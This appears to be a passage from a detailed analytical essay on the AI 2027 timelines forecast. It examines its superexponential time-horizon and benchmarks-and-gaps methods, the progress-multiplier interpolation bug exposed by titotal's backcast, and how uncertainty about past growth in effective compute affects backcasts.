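In April 2025 Lifland gave 45% to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential and 10% to subexponential. Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%. A revision in May started the chance of superexponential growth lower, at 25% for the time-horizon method, and raised it as horizons lengthened. This fits the argument better, and it moved Lifland's median date on this method back by five months. The same revision added uncertainty about d. By 2026 Lifland gave about 90% to superexponential growth, with a wide spread of values for d, some so close to 1 that the growth is barely distinguishable from exponential.

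### Adding up gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, which he and Jurkovic call "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, such as speeding up a program that trains a model. They used five of its seven tasks and counted the benchmark as saturated at an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person could score with eight hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores over time. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026, and they then adjusted that date by judgement.

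An AI that saturates RE-Bench still falls short of a superhuman coder. RE-Bench tasks involve little code and are scored automatically, whereas engineers at an AI company work in huge codebases and often have to work out for themselves whether their changes worked. The forecasters listed these shortfalls and estimated the size of each in 2024-months. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied separate estimates from two professional forecasters.

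| Gap (median, in 2024-months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

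Adding the gaps makes sense only if they don't overlap. But developers work on all of them at once, so by the time an AI can do month-long tasks, it will also have become better at handling large codebases. The forecasters therefore defined a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the last, and estimated only the extra progress needed after reaching the previous one. Lifland's figure for several interacting projects is so low because he thought an AI that had reached the previous milestone would already have most of the skills needed.

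The estimates mix data and guesswork. For longer tasks, Lifland's ranges imply a horizon of about 2.7 hours when RE-Bench is saturated and a required horizon of about 90 hours, which is five doublings away. At a median of three months per doubling, that takes fifteen 2024-months, close to the simulated median of 18. For larger codebases, he judged the increase in code to be equivalent to two doublings of task length. He allowed three months for each doubling, then halved the total because the tasks would not be getting harder in any other way at the same time.

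The estimate for the feedback gap shows how rough the process could be. Lifland guessed that taking away automatic scoring on RE-Bench would set progress back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because scoring is only part of the difficulty, and then by 10% to 50%, because earlier milestones would have covered much of the ground. He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the three ranges, and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months, which gives a median of 6. Multiplying the ranges' logarithmic midpoints gives about 4, but the difference hardly matters with an interval that wide.

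Jurkovic took a more empirical approach to the same gap. METR sorts its tasks by how "messy" they are, meaning how much they resemble real work with unclear goals and poor feedback. He took the best success rate on messy tasks and found when models had first reached that rate on the tidier ones. The lag was 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer tasks. These are calendar months between late 2023 and early 2025, and he used them to inform an estimate in 2024-months. Treating the two units as equivalent is natural if progress was steady over that period. If progress sped up in the middle of 2024, a lag that spans the change combines months with different amounts of progress.

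The sums in the table are slightly lower than the medians the model would produce, because most of the distributions have long upper tails. The simulation also correlates the gaps, so a high value for one tends to come with high values for the rest. This makes very short and very long totals more common than if the gaps were independent.

### From 2024-months to calendar months

Both methods produce a distance in 2024-months. If AI research continued at its 2024 rate, the forecaster could count forward that many calendar months to get a date. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI systems to speed up the research, so they had to simulate how long it would take to cover that distance.

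The speedup enters through the AI R&D progress multiplier, which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines as the speed of algorithmic progress with AI help relative to humans alone. The multiplier, m, affects algorithms only. AI help with research doesn't make chips arrive any sooner in this model, so compute keeps its ordinary pace. With equal shares, each calendar month adds

**½ × 1 + ½ × m = (1 + m) / 2**

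If algorithmic progress is m times as fast as in 2024, the number of 2024-months of progress in one calendar month is (1 + m) / 2. When m is 3, that is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. The result is the same in OOMs. In an ordinary month, compute and algorithms each add 0.054 OOMs, for a total of 0.109. Tripling the algorithmic part to 0.163 raises the total to 0.218, which is twice as much.

The published code matches this description. At each step, it calculates the fraction of the distance covered so far, uses it to set the multiplier, averages the algorithmic rate and the compute rate, and adds the resulting progress to the total. The loop stops when the total reaches the distance to the superhuman coder. The compute rate is 1 until 2029 and lower after that. A similar adjustment from 2028 accounts for slower growth in the number of human researchers.

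With an algorithmic share of 55%, as in Lifland's May revision, a multiplier m of 3 would give 0.45 + 0.55 × 3 = 2.1 2024-months per calendar month under the same rule. The share therefore matters once m differs from 1, so counting in months only delays the need to estimate algorithmic progress.

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have a multiplier of about 8.5 (80% interval 2.5 to 40), and Jurkovic about 5.5 (2 to 20). For the AI systems of early 2025, the time-horizon method used roughly 1.1. The model has to fill in the values between, and the intended formula was

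**m(f) = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1))^f**

where m₀ is the starting multiplier, m₁ the multiplier of a superhuman coder, and f the fraction of the distance covered so far. Subtracting 1 isolates the part of the speed that comes from AI, which is 10% at the start and 750% at the end. That part grows by a constant factor for each 2024-month of progress, so going from a 10% speedup to 20% takes as much progress as going from 100% to 200%. Halfway along, m is 1 + 0.1 × 75^0.5 = 1.87. The published code left out the subtraction, an error that made intermediate speedups too large.

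In the intended formula, the distance in 2024-months for Lifland's exponential case is 77. This is the sum of 73 for the time horizon and 4 for making the AI fast and cheap enough, which is his median allowance.

| Distance covered | Multiplier | 2024-months per calendar month | Calendar months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.15 | 18 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 1.43 | 33 |
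| 75% | 3.55 | 2.27 | 44 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 4.75 | 50 |

The first half of the distance takes 33 months and the second half 17. The forecasters then subtract a little over a month, because companies' internal models are better than the public ones METR tests. Counting from April 2025 gives a superhuman coder in about May 2029, if one ignores the slowdowns from 2028. Without any speedup from AI, the date would be August 2031. With d at 0.9, the distance in 2024-months is 41, which takes about 27 calendar months and gives May 2027.

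The April 2025 model itself gave earlier dates for the same median settings, mostly because of the interpolation error. The AI Futures Project reports dates of September 2028 for exponential growth and January 2027 for superexponential growth.

This kind of forecast is a distribution of dates, so the model runs the loop many times. Each run draws a doubling time, a required horizon, a multiplier and so on from the forecaster's ranges, and produces one date. In April 2025, Lifland's median with the time-horizon method was August 2027, with an 80% interval from late 2025 to 2039. His median with the gaps method was December 2028, with an 80% interval from late 2025 to beyond 2050.

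The loop treats compute and algorithms as separate contributions, which is questionable if growth in compute raises A. With m at 1, halving the growth of compute lowers total progress only to 0.75 2024-months per month. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from a different theory, in which the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. The paper plots OpenAI's total research compute from 2018 to 2025 beside the time horizons of its models, and the two lines have nearly the same slope on a logarithmic scale. The theory predicts this, but two quantities that both grow exponentially can look like this whether or not one drives the other. The plot can't show what would happen if compute growth slowed, because that hasn't happened yet.

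### Replacing months with log effective compute

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single AI Futures Model, which extrapolates time horizons directly against log effective compute. It uses the same basic curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many OOMs as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and a month is 0.109 OOMs, that doubling takes 0.49 OOMs. Lifland's ten-year horizon is then 8.0 OOMs away if d is 1, and 4.0 if d is 0.9.

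The important difference between the models is how they convert calendar time into progress along the axis. The older model began with a rate of one 2024-month per month and adjusted it. The newer one projects the leading company's training compute, experiment compute and research staff for each year, then calculates the growth of effective compute from them, allowing for diminishing returns to research. The conversion rate is now a result of the calculation, so the model doesn't have to treat 2024 as a normal year.

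This makes the uncertainty about A visible again. An error in A still cancels out when growth is steady, as it does with months, but not when the growth rates of compute and algorithms change separately. Suppose compute grows 4.5x a year, and then its growth in OOMs per year halves. Total progress falls to 71% of its old rate if algorithms improve 3x a year, but only to 80% if they improve 10x a year.

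Changing the axis doesn't determine the value of d, and the newer model depends on d as heavily as the old one did. When Kokotajlo tried a purely exponential trend with his other settings unchanged, the date for an automated coder, a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date moved earlier, to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for being "extremely sensitive to time horizon" and offers an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33.

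New measurements may not resolve this soon. The best 50% time horizon was around 14 hours when Lifland recorded his AXRP interview, and he described METR's tasks as basically saturated. His intuitions about easier doublings concern tasks that take people months or years. METR would have to build such tasks and pay people to complete them before anyone could see whether doublings get easier at that length.

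## What did the backcasts of the AI 2027 model show?

A backcast compares the AI 2027 timelines forecast with the past, since nobody can yet compare it with AI systems that do months or years of work. Lifland and Jurkovic did not run one before publishing. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, ran one in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

### Running the model in reverse

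The model normally moves forward one day at a time, adding each day's progress to the total. titotal made the time step negative, so each step subtracted progress. The formula for the AI R&D progress multiplier then gives a value for any past date. He thought this was a fair test because 2025 is not a special time, and someone who had started the simulation in 2022 should get the same relative speeds.

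With Jurkovic's median settings, the model's rate of AI progress was about 0.6 in 2022 and about 1.1 in 2025. titotal concluded that progress in the model was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. (The rounded figures imply 83%, so the 2022 rate was probably nearer 0.66.) The 66% figure conflicted with Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools from 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

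titotal's graph understates the mismatch because it shows the overall rate, which is an average of compute, fixed at 1, and algorithms. For the average to be 0.6, the multiplier on algorithmic progress has to be about 0.2, which would mean that AI tools made researchers five times slower. Researchers can ignore a tool that doesn't help them, so the multiplier should never be much below 1. In the published formula, however, it shrinks towards zero in the distant past, and the overall rate shrinks towards 0.5.

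titotal had a guess about what had gone wrong. The forecasters had set the 2025 multiplier at about 1.1, in the middle of Jurkovic's range, and assumed that the model would then agree with his estimate. But a multiplier of 1.1 in 2025 represents a 10% speedup only if the multiplier was 1 before AI tools arrived. titotal calculated that the published formula could give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if a superhuman coder had a multiplier of 1.17. Jurkovic's median was about 5.5.

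titotal also plotted the model's time horizons against METR's measurements. The superexponential curve (d = 0.9) did not match the historical data at all. The exponential curve came closer but was still not a strong fit. He assumed that most of the measurements would fall inside the forecast's 80% interval, but he didn't think real data should be "an edge case" of a model. He saw no justification for giving the superexponential curve 40% of the probability.

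The superexponential curve did so badly because two effects flattened it. First, doublings take longer as the curve goes back in time. If the next one takes 4.5 2024-months, the last one took 5.0 and the one before that 5.6. Second, the low multipliers made each past calendar month worth less than one 2024-month. Both effects make the curve overestimate the time horizons of past AI systems.

Readers could not have seen this from the chart on the AI 2027 website, whose curve ran close to the horizons of past models. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the timelines model had not produced the curve. The curve's doublings were supposed to get 15% easier each time instead of 10%, and the chart left out the two earliest models in METR's data, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forecasters told titotal that those models' horizons were too short to be meaningful. He asked why GPT-3's 2-second horizon was meaningless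 when GPT-3.5's 8-second horizon was not.

### The missing subtraction

About six months later, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters blamed the poor backcasts largely on a bug in the published code, which interpolated the multiplier itself instead of the multiplier minus one.

Halfway to the milestone, the published code used a multiplier of 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, instead of the intended 1.87. Progress at that point, measured in 2024-months per calendar month, was therefore 2.03 instead of 1.43.

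The table shows both methods for a multiplier that starts at 1.09 in early 2025 and reaches 8.5 after 60 2024-months.

| 2024-months from early 2025 | Multiplier, published method | Multiplier, intended method |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.14 | 1.001 |
| −36 | 0.32 | 1.006 |
| −24 | 0.48 | 1.015 |
| −12 | 0.72 | 1.037 |
| 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| +30 | 3.04 | 1.82 |
| +60 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two methods give the same values at the start and at the milestone, because the forecasters set those values. Between those points, the published method overstates how much AI speeds up research, and before the start it implies that AI slowed research down. Running the model backwards exposed the error because a slowdown was obviously wrong. The forecasters had missed it when running the model forwards, where a multiplier of 3 on the way to 8.5 looks reasonable.

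titotal's figure of 1.17 therefore describes only the published formula. With the subtraction in place, one curve can be close to 1 in 2022, 1.09 in 2025 and 8.5 for a superhuman coder.

AI Futures Project concedes that its write-ups were too imprecise to prove what Lifland had intended. The best evidence of his intent is the original code, which stored each multiplier minus one. That would have been an odd choice if he had wanted to interpolate the full multiplier. Lifland took responsibility and said he should have caught the bug.

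The fix alone made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. Combined with other corrections from titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the forecasters themselves, it moved Lifland's median on the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, but rejected most of titotal's criticisms and continued to give superexponential growth substantial weight.

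### The repaired backcast of AI's contribution to research

To test the intended method, the forecasters needed to know how much AI had already sped up research. Nobody had measured this, so they collected estimates for a series of older models from six people: Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They treated GPT-2's multiplier as exactly 1, meaning no speedup. For each later model, they subtracted 1 from each person's multiplier, took the geometric mean of the results and added 1 back. For example, estimates of 1.05 and 1.20 would combine to 1.10. The combined estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.09.

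They then drew a curve from 1.09 at Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 8.5 after 60 months of progress at the 2024 rate, roughly the median distance to a superhuman coder in the original model. If x is the number of 2024-months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and is negative for earlier dates, the multiplier is

**M(x) = 1 + 0.09 × (7.5 / 0.09)^(x/60)**

AI's contribution is 0.09 in early 2025 and 7.5 at the milestone. It grows 83-fold over 60 2024-months, doubling about every 9.4 2024-months. Going back 12 2024-months from early 2025 multiplies the contribution by 83^(−0.2), or 0.41, which leaves 0.037 and gives a multiplier of about 1.04. Going back 60 divides the contribution by 83, which gives a multiplier of 1.001.

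The forecasters compared this curve with the pooled estimates and found that it no longer conflicted with their views of the past. The differences seemed to be within the uncertainty of the estimates. For GPT-3, which came out 57 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula gives 1.0013 and the pooled estimate was 1.0008.

This result is much better than 0.2, but it is not strong evidence for the model. The forecasters compared their formula with the opinions of six people, three of whom had worked on AI 2027 or its timelines forecast. They collected the estimates before looking at the backcast, which makes it less likely that anyone adjusted a guess to fit. But the intended formula cannot go below 1, and the forecasters had taken its 2025 value from the same pooled estimates, so the backcast tested only how quickly AI's contribution had grown from almost nothing to 9%.

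The forecasters also fitted the curve to the estimates for GPT-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extended it forwards. AI's contribution grew from 0.0008 to 0.09 over 57 months, and at that pace the multiplier reaches about 14 after another 60. They thought this looked pretty good for such a simple method, and 14 is well inside Lifland's 80% interval of 2.5 to 40 for a superhuman coder. But the result depends on a guess that GPT-3 sped up research by 0.08%, and nobody could tell 0.08% from 0.2%. If the true figure was 0.2%, the same extension gives a multiplier of about 6.

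All of these calculations treat each past calendar month as one 2024-month. AI Futures Project says it would ideally have adjusted the past points for changes in the growth of effective compute, but did not because growth had been "somewhat close to constant". In a footnote, the forecasters add that they didn't think an adjustment would change their conclusions, based on their newer model, which estimates past growth explicitly. They also point out that titotal made the same simplification.

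Fixing the bug made this assumption matter more. In the published code, the multipliers were so low that the model subtracted much less than one 2024-month for each past calendar month. With the intended formula, the multiplier stays between 1 and 1.1, so the overall rate stays between 1 and 1.05. A backcast of time horizons then does almost nothing except subtract elapsed time.

### The horizon curves change places

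Before fixing the bug, the forecasters repeated titotal's horizon backcast with Lifland's settings. They also plotted a typical run of the full simulation for each growth type. From the runs that reached a superhuman coder in the median month, they chose the one closest to that group's median path. They agreed with titotal that the exponential curve looked decent but not great and that the superexponential curve looked poor. But their exponential curve fitted much better than his, and they suspected a mistake in his calculation.

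After the fix, the superexponential curve fitted well and the exponential one fitted worse. In METR's data, GPT-3 has an 80% time horizon of about 2 seconds, compared with 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows why the fits differed by applying both versions of the forecasting model to the 57 months between the two AI models, using Lifland's median settings.

| Growth of time horizons | Progress subtracted, published code | GPT-3's horizon | Progress subtracted, repaired code | GPT-3's horizon |
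|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 46 | 0.8 seconds | 58 | 0.1 seconds |
| Superexponential (d = 0.9) | 41 | 13 seconds | 57 | 4 seconds |

*Progress is in 2024-months.*

The exponential curve is closer to 2 seconds with the published code because two errors partly cancel out. Its doubling time of 4.5 months is faster than METR's long-run figure of 7 months, so extending it backwards should make old models look too weak. But the bug slowed the simulated past progress. At an overall rate of 0.66, a doubling that needs 4.5 2024-months takes 6.8 calendar months, which is close to METR's long-run figure. Fixing the bug removed this accidental correction.

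The forecasters had expected the exponential curve to fit old data badly because of its fast doubling time. After the fix, the curve did worse on the three earliest models but better on those from 2024 onwards.

In the superexponential curve, d already makes past doublings slower, so the curve does not need the bug for that. The forecasters admitted that the curve's good fit was "in significant part due to luck", since they had not tested the backcast before publishing. They said that if they had, they would have found and fixed the bug.

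The fix does not work for the forecast's other method, benchmarks and gaps. That method starts from the date when an AI saturates RE-Bench, which Lifland put almost two years away, and assumes a horizon of about two and a half hours then. titotal extended the method's horizon curve back from that date and found the exponential version "nowhere near the data". At three months per doubling, the horizon in early 2025 would have been about one minute, but METR had measured 15 minutes.

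AI Futures Project replied that the two horizons are different quantities, because this method times tasks by how long top experts take and METR's testers are slower. The forecasters guessed that correcting for this would raise the curves perhaps fivefold. The superexponential curve would then fit recent models better but models from before 2023 worse. The exponential curve would still fit poorly, with a horizon of about five minutes in early 2025.

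### How much should a backcast count?

titotal's standard comes from physics, where he says people want a model to have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation" before they base decisions on it. He thought the AI 2027 model had neither. The forecasters replied that AI progress is harder to predict than physical systems, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

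The forecasters also objected to relying heavily on METR's data for the past. The measurements are few and noisy, and the trend joins three sets of tasks with different properties. Models from before 2023 could do so little that METR tested them on Software Atomic Actions, a separate set of very short tasks. The forecasters gave much less weight to anything before GPT-3.5, and somewhat less to GPT-3.5 itself. They thought GPT-3 should have an 80% horizon of essentially zero.

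This complaint about the data is reasonable, but the curves differ most for the early models. At GPT-3's date, the repaired curves are more than 30-fold apart. Two years before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the exponential curve gives a horizon of about 20 seconds and the superexponential curve about 52 seconds, only a 2.6-fold difference. A forecaster who discounts GPT-3 therefore can't treat the superexponential curve's good fit to it as much evidence for that curve.

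Even a good fit to past data would be weak evidence for a forecast, as titotal showed. He fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's eleven measurements, and they looked almost identical over the past. The superexponential curve, with each doubling 8.4% easier than the last, reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. The forecasters liked this part of the critique enough to say it would have suited their own blog.

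A backcast is better at finding faults in models than at choosing between models that pass. The forecasters have since used backcasts in roughly this way. For their next model, they chose a median d of 0.92, close to titotal's fitted value of 0.916, and rejected values such as 0.7 partly because those values produced poor backcasts.

Zvi Mowshowitz gave backcasts less weight in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He accepted titotal's point about the multiplier as "technically correct" and said the model needed reworking. But he thought that even if AI sped up research by only 10% between 2022 and 2025, it could speed it up far more later, because an AI agent is of little use until it passes some threshold of ability. He also argued that the superexponential curves describe something that will happen in the future, so nobody should expect them to match the past.

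His first point is right, and the repaired formula behaves that way. His second would be a good defence of a model in which doublings start getting easier at some later point, but the superexponential branch of the April 2025 model applied d = 0.9 from its first doubling. If doublings were already getting easier then, it is fair to ask whether they had been getting easier a year or two before, and the model included no reason for the change to begin in April 2025.

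By August 2026 Lifland was still unsure how much weight to give backcasts. He told AXRP that he expects superexponential growth eventually because of arguments about very capable AI, and that past data hardly affect this belief. Choosing d to match the past therefore felt "a bit cheating" to him. He still gave the past some weight, because he thought it was better for a model to fit the data.

Lifland also described another error in how the original model treated AI's help with research. The model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as fast, algorithms would improve twice as fast. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI that sped up research a millionfold would still produce little progress if algorithms were already close to their limit. Like the missing subtraction, this error made the forecast dates too early.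 The repaired backcast could not have exposed it, because the AI speedup multiplier was so close to 1 in the past that the error would have had almost no effect on the results.

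## Does a roughly constant growth rate justify holding it fixed in a backcast?

The repaired backcast of the AI 2027 model subtracts one 2024-month of progress for every calendar month it goes back. This assumes that effective compute grew at its 2024 rate throughout, but the forecasters claimed only that its growth had been close to constant. Whether that is close enough depends on the quantity being backcast, because the same error in the growth rate barely changes the result for AI's contribution to research but badly distorts the result for time horizons.

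### Growth from one GPT to the next

OpenAI's main models allow a rough check of the growth rate over several years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts GPT-2's training compute at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4's at 2.1 × 10²⁵, an increase of about 10,000x, or 4 OOMs. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year multiplies this by 80 over the four years between them, for a total of 5.9 OOMs, or about 1.5 a year. With post-training gains included, the paper estimates an increase of about ten million-fold, or 1.75 OOMs a year.

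One AI Futures Model author estimates that GPT-5 had 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so effective compute grew by about 1.65 OOMs a year. This figure includes post-training, so the comparable rate for the earlier period is 1.75. The two rates differ by 6%, so growth looks very steady over the six and a half years they cover.

The growth rate looks less steady if GPT-4 is dated from the end of its training, which OpenAI reportedly finished by August 2022, seven months before release. With that date, effective compute grew by 2.0 OOMs a year before GPT-4 and 1.3 a year after it. Even if OpenAI also finished training GPT-5 three months before release, the later rate only rises to about 1.45, still more than a quarter below the earlier one.

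Adding GPT-3 to the comparison shows where the growth came from.

| Interval | Years | Training compute (OOMs) | Algorithms and post-training (OOMs) | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 1.25 | 2.2 | about 0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.65 |

The top row has no algorithmic progress because, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, GPT-3 apparently had no major algorithmic innovations over GPT-2. The paper also places most post-training gains after GPT-3. The GPT-5 row uses an assumed training compute of about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's, with the rest of the 4 OOMs attributed to better methods.

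The growth rate of effective compute stays fairly level, but growth in training compute slows from 1.8 OOMs a year to 0.65 and then to 0.3. Algorithmic progress had to speed up by about the right amount each time to offset the slowdown. That may have happened, since developers put their effort where it helps most. But it means the case for constant growth depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which is much harder to measure than compute.

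Compute growth also looks more uneven than it was if judged only by OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives a steadier 4.2x a year for the ten largest models at each date from 2018 to May 2024. That series is the right one for estimating the growth of the largest training runs. But METR measured the time horizons of particular models, several of them OpenAI's, and the compute used to train those models grew in jumps.

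### How much of the constancy is measured?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates the 80x gain from algorithms between GPT-2 and GPT-4 by compounding the average rate in the 2024 study of language models, 3x a year, over four years. The figure does not come from comparing the two models' methods, and the paper says in a footnote that the real gain may have been between 5x and 50x. The post-training gain of about 20x similarly comes from compounding Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year over 2.75 years.

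Only the training compute comes from estimates of individual models, and according to the paper, recent estimates may partly reflect other estimated trends, including the trend in training efficiency.

Adding the same positive number to every year's growth rate makes the rates look steadier. OpenAI's training compute, measured in OOMs a year, grew 2.7 times as fast between GPT-2 and GPT-3 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Adding Lifland's 0.80 OOMs a year for algorithms to both periods reduces the ratio to 1.8. The total now looks more constant, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about algorithms in either period.

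The estimate of 4 OOMs between GPT-4 and GPT-5 also comes from a model, and benchmark scores suggest a smaller gap. At the *Rosetta Stone* study's average value of k, the score difference corresponds to 2.7 OOMs, or 1.1 a year. The highest and lowest values of k from the Llama families give 0.9 and 1.6 a year, both below the 1.65 a year implied by 4 OOMs. The two estimates could still be compatible if GPT-5's methods helped more with long coding tasks than with the study's benchmarks. In that case, though, the growth rate of effective compute would depend on the task, and a forecaster would have to specify which task they meant.

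There is little direct evidence on whether algorithmic progress was steady. Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* cites an analysis that uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among causes. The analysis attributes 5% to 40% of progress in language models to algorithms, falling to about 5% to 15% after the transformer. If training compute grew by a constant 0.65 OOMs a year, a fall in the algorithmic share from 40% to 10% would cut total growth from 1.08 OOMs a year to 0.72.

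Anson Ho, the study's first author, told Lifland that the fall wasn't robust. He also guessed that algorithmic progress in text prediction had recently been somewhat slower than 3x a year. Yet he thought that most AI progress in the previous two years came from algorithms rather than more training compute. These views are consistent if much of the algorithmic progress came from post-training. They also suggest that "3x a year" describes rather different activities in 2019 and 2024.

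The best argument for steady algorithmic progress is theoretical. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker borrow an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ**

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, as before, and X is the compute developers use for experiments. A larger β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means additional experiments help more. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to X^λ / A^β. This rate is constant when X^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which happens when A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of X. If A grows faster than this, its growth slows because ideas become harder to find, and if it grows more slowly, the additional experiments speed it up.

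If experiment compute grows at a constant rate, algorithmic progress should settle at a constant rate too. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that progress gets halfway to that rate within months. Their chart of OpenAI's research compute is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means that compute grew at a roughly constant rate.

This is a decent reason to expect A to have grown steadily, but it doesn't establish the rate to within 20%. The paper reconstructs OpenAI's compute from tax filings, estimates of spending, and guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how well it used them. On a chart that covers several orders of magnitude, a year or two of growth at three quarters of the usual pace is easy to miss. Experiment compute is also the only input in the equation, but researchers matter too, and the paper cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew by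 1.6x a year.

### What a 20% error costs

Suppose effective compute grew 20% more slowly over the past five years than it did in 2024. Those 60 calendar months then contained only 48 months of progress at the 2024 rate, so a backcast that subtracts 60 months of progress subtracts 12 too many.

Subtracting 60 2024-months instead of 48 hardly changes the estimate of AI's contribution to research. The forecasters' repaired curve gives a multiplier of 1.001 after subtracting 60 and 1.003 after subtracting 48, and no survey of researchers could detect that 0.2% difference.

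If the time horizon doubles every 4.5 2024-months, however, the backcast removes 13.3 doublings when it should remove 10.7. The extra 2.7 doublings make the time horizon of AI from five years ago look about one-sixth as long as it should.

| Past growth compared with the 2024 rate | 2024-months in 60 calendar months | Research multiplier | Horizon, exponential | Horizon, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
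| 20% faster | 72 | 1.0004 | 0.01 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| The same | 60 | 1.001 | 0.09 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| 20% slower | 48 | 1.003 | 0.55 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| 50% slower | 30 | 1.010 | 9 seconds | 31 seconds |

*Every row starts in early 2025 from a multiplier of 1.09 and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.*

The largest value in the exponential column is more than 600 times the smallest. The superexponential curve is less sensitive because its past doublings took more effective compute. Subtracting 12 months too many removes only about 1.2 doublings from it, a 2.2x error.

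In the exponential case the error follows a simple formula. If past growth was a fraction q of the 2024 rate, a backcast over T months with t 2024-months per doubling gets the horizon wrong by a factor of

**2^((1 − q) × T / t)**

To keep the error within a factor of two over five years, the forecaster has to know the average growth rate to within 7.5%. Over two years the tolerance is about 19%, and over one year it is 37.5%. Estimates of past growth in effective compute may well be precise enough for a backcast of a year or two, but they are far too imprecise for one of five years.

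The research multiplier avoids this problem mainly because its formula adds 1 to AI's contribution. That contribution grows by a factor of 2.4 between 60 and 48 2024-months, from 0.11% to 0.26%, but both numbers are tiny compared with 1.

That protection disappears when the forecasters extend their curve into the future. Their resulting multiplier of about 14 assumes that the 57 calendar months between GPT-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet contained the same number of 2024-months. If past growth was 20% slower, they contained only 46 2024-months. AI's contribution then grows faster per 2024-month, and the multiplier rises to about 46, outside Lifland's 80% interval of 2.5 to 40. If past growth was 20% faster, the multiplier falls to about 7.

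So the forecasters could safely skip the adjustment for past changes in growth when they backcast the multiplier, but the adjustment could matter more than the interpolation bug did for the curve they extended forwards.

### One equation with two unknowns

A forecaster might hope to avoid the problem by using the time horizons themselves to work out how fast effective compute grew. Unfortunately, horizons and release dates don't contain enough information. The calendar time for one doubling of the horizon is

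**doubling time = effective compute per doubling / growth rate of effective compute**

with the numerator in OOMs and the growth rate in OOMs a year. METR's long-run doubling time of seven months is 0.58 years. This is consistent with doublings that need 0.76 OOMs and effective compute that grows by 1.31 OOMs a year. It is equally consistent with doublings that need 1.02 OOMs and growth of 1.75 OOMs a year. Plotting horizons against dates reveals only the ratio.

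Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind won't solve it, however precisely METR measures each model.

When a backcast holds growth fixed at the 2024 rate, the repaired superexponential curve comes much closer than the exponential one to GPT-3's 2-second horizon, so it seems more accurate.

The exponential curve matches GPT-3 exactly if the 57 calendar months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet contained 40 2024-months, so that past growth was 30% slower than in 2024. The superexponential curve matches exactly if they contained 69, so that past growth was 21% faster. The evidence on past growth is too weak to rule out either. Fixing the rate at its 2024 value therefore largely determines which curve fits better before the forecaster looks at any horizons.

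Separating the two unknowns requires measuring one of them without using release dates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* by comparing models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Within such a family A is fixed, so any change in the horizon comes from training compute.

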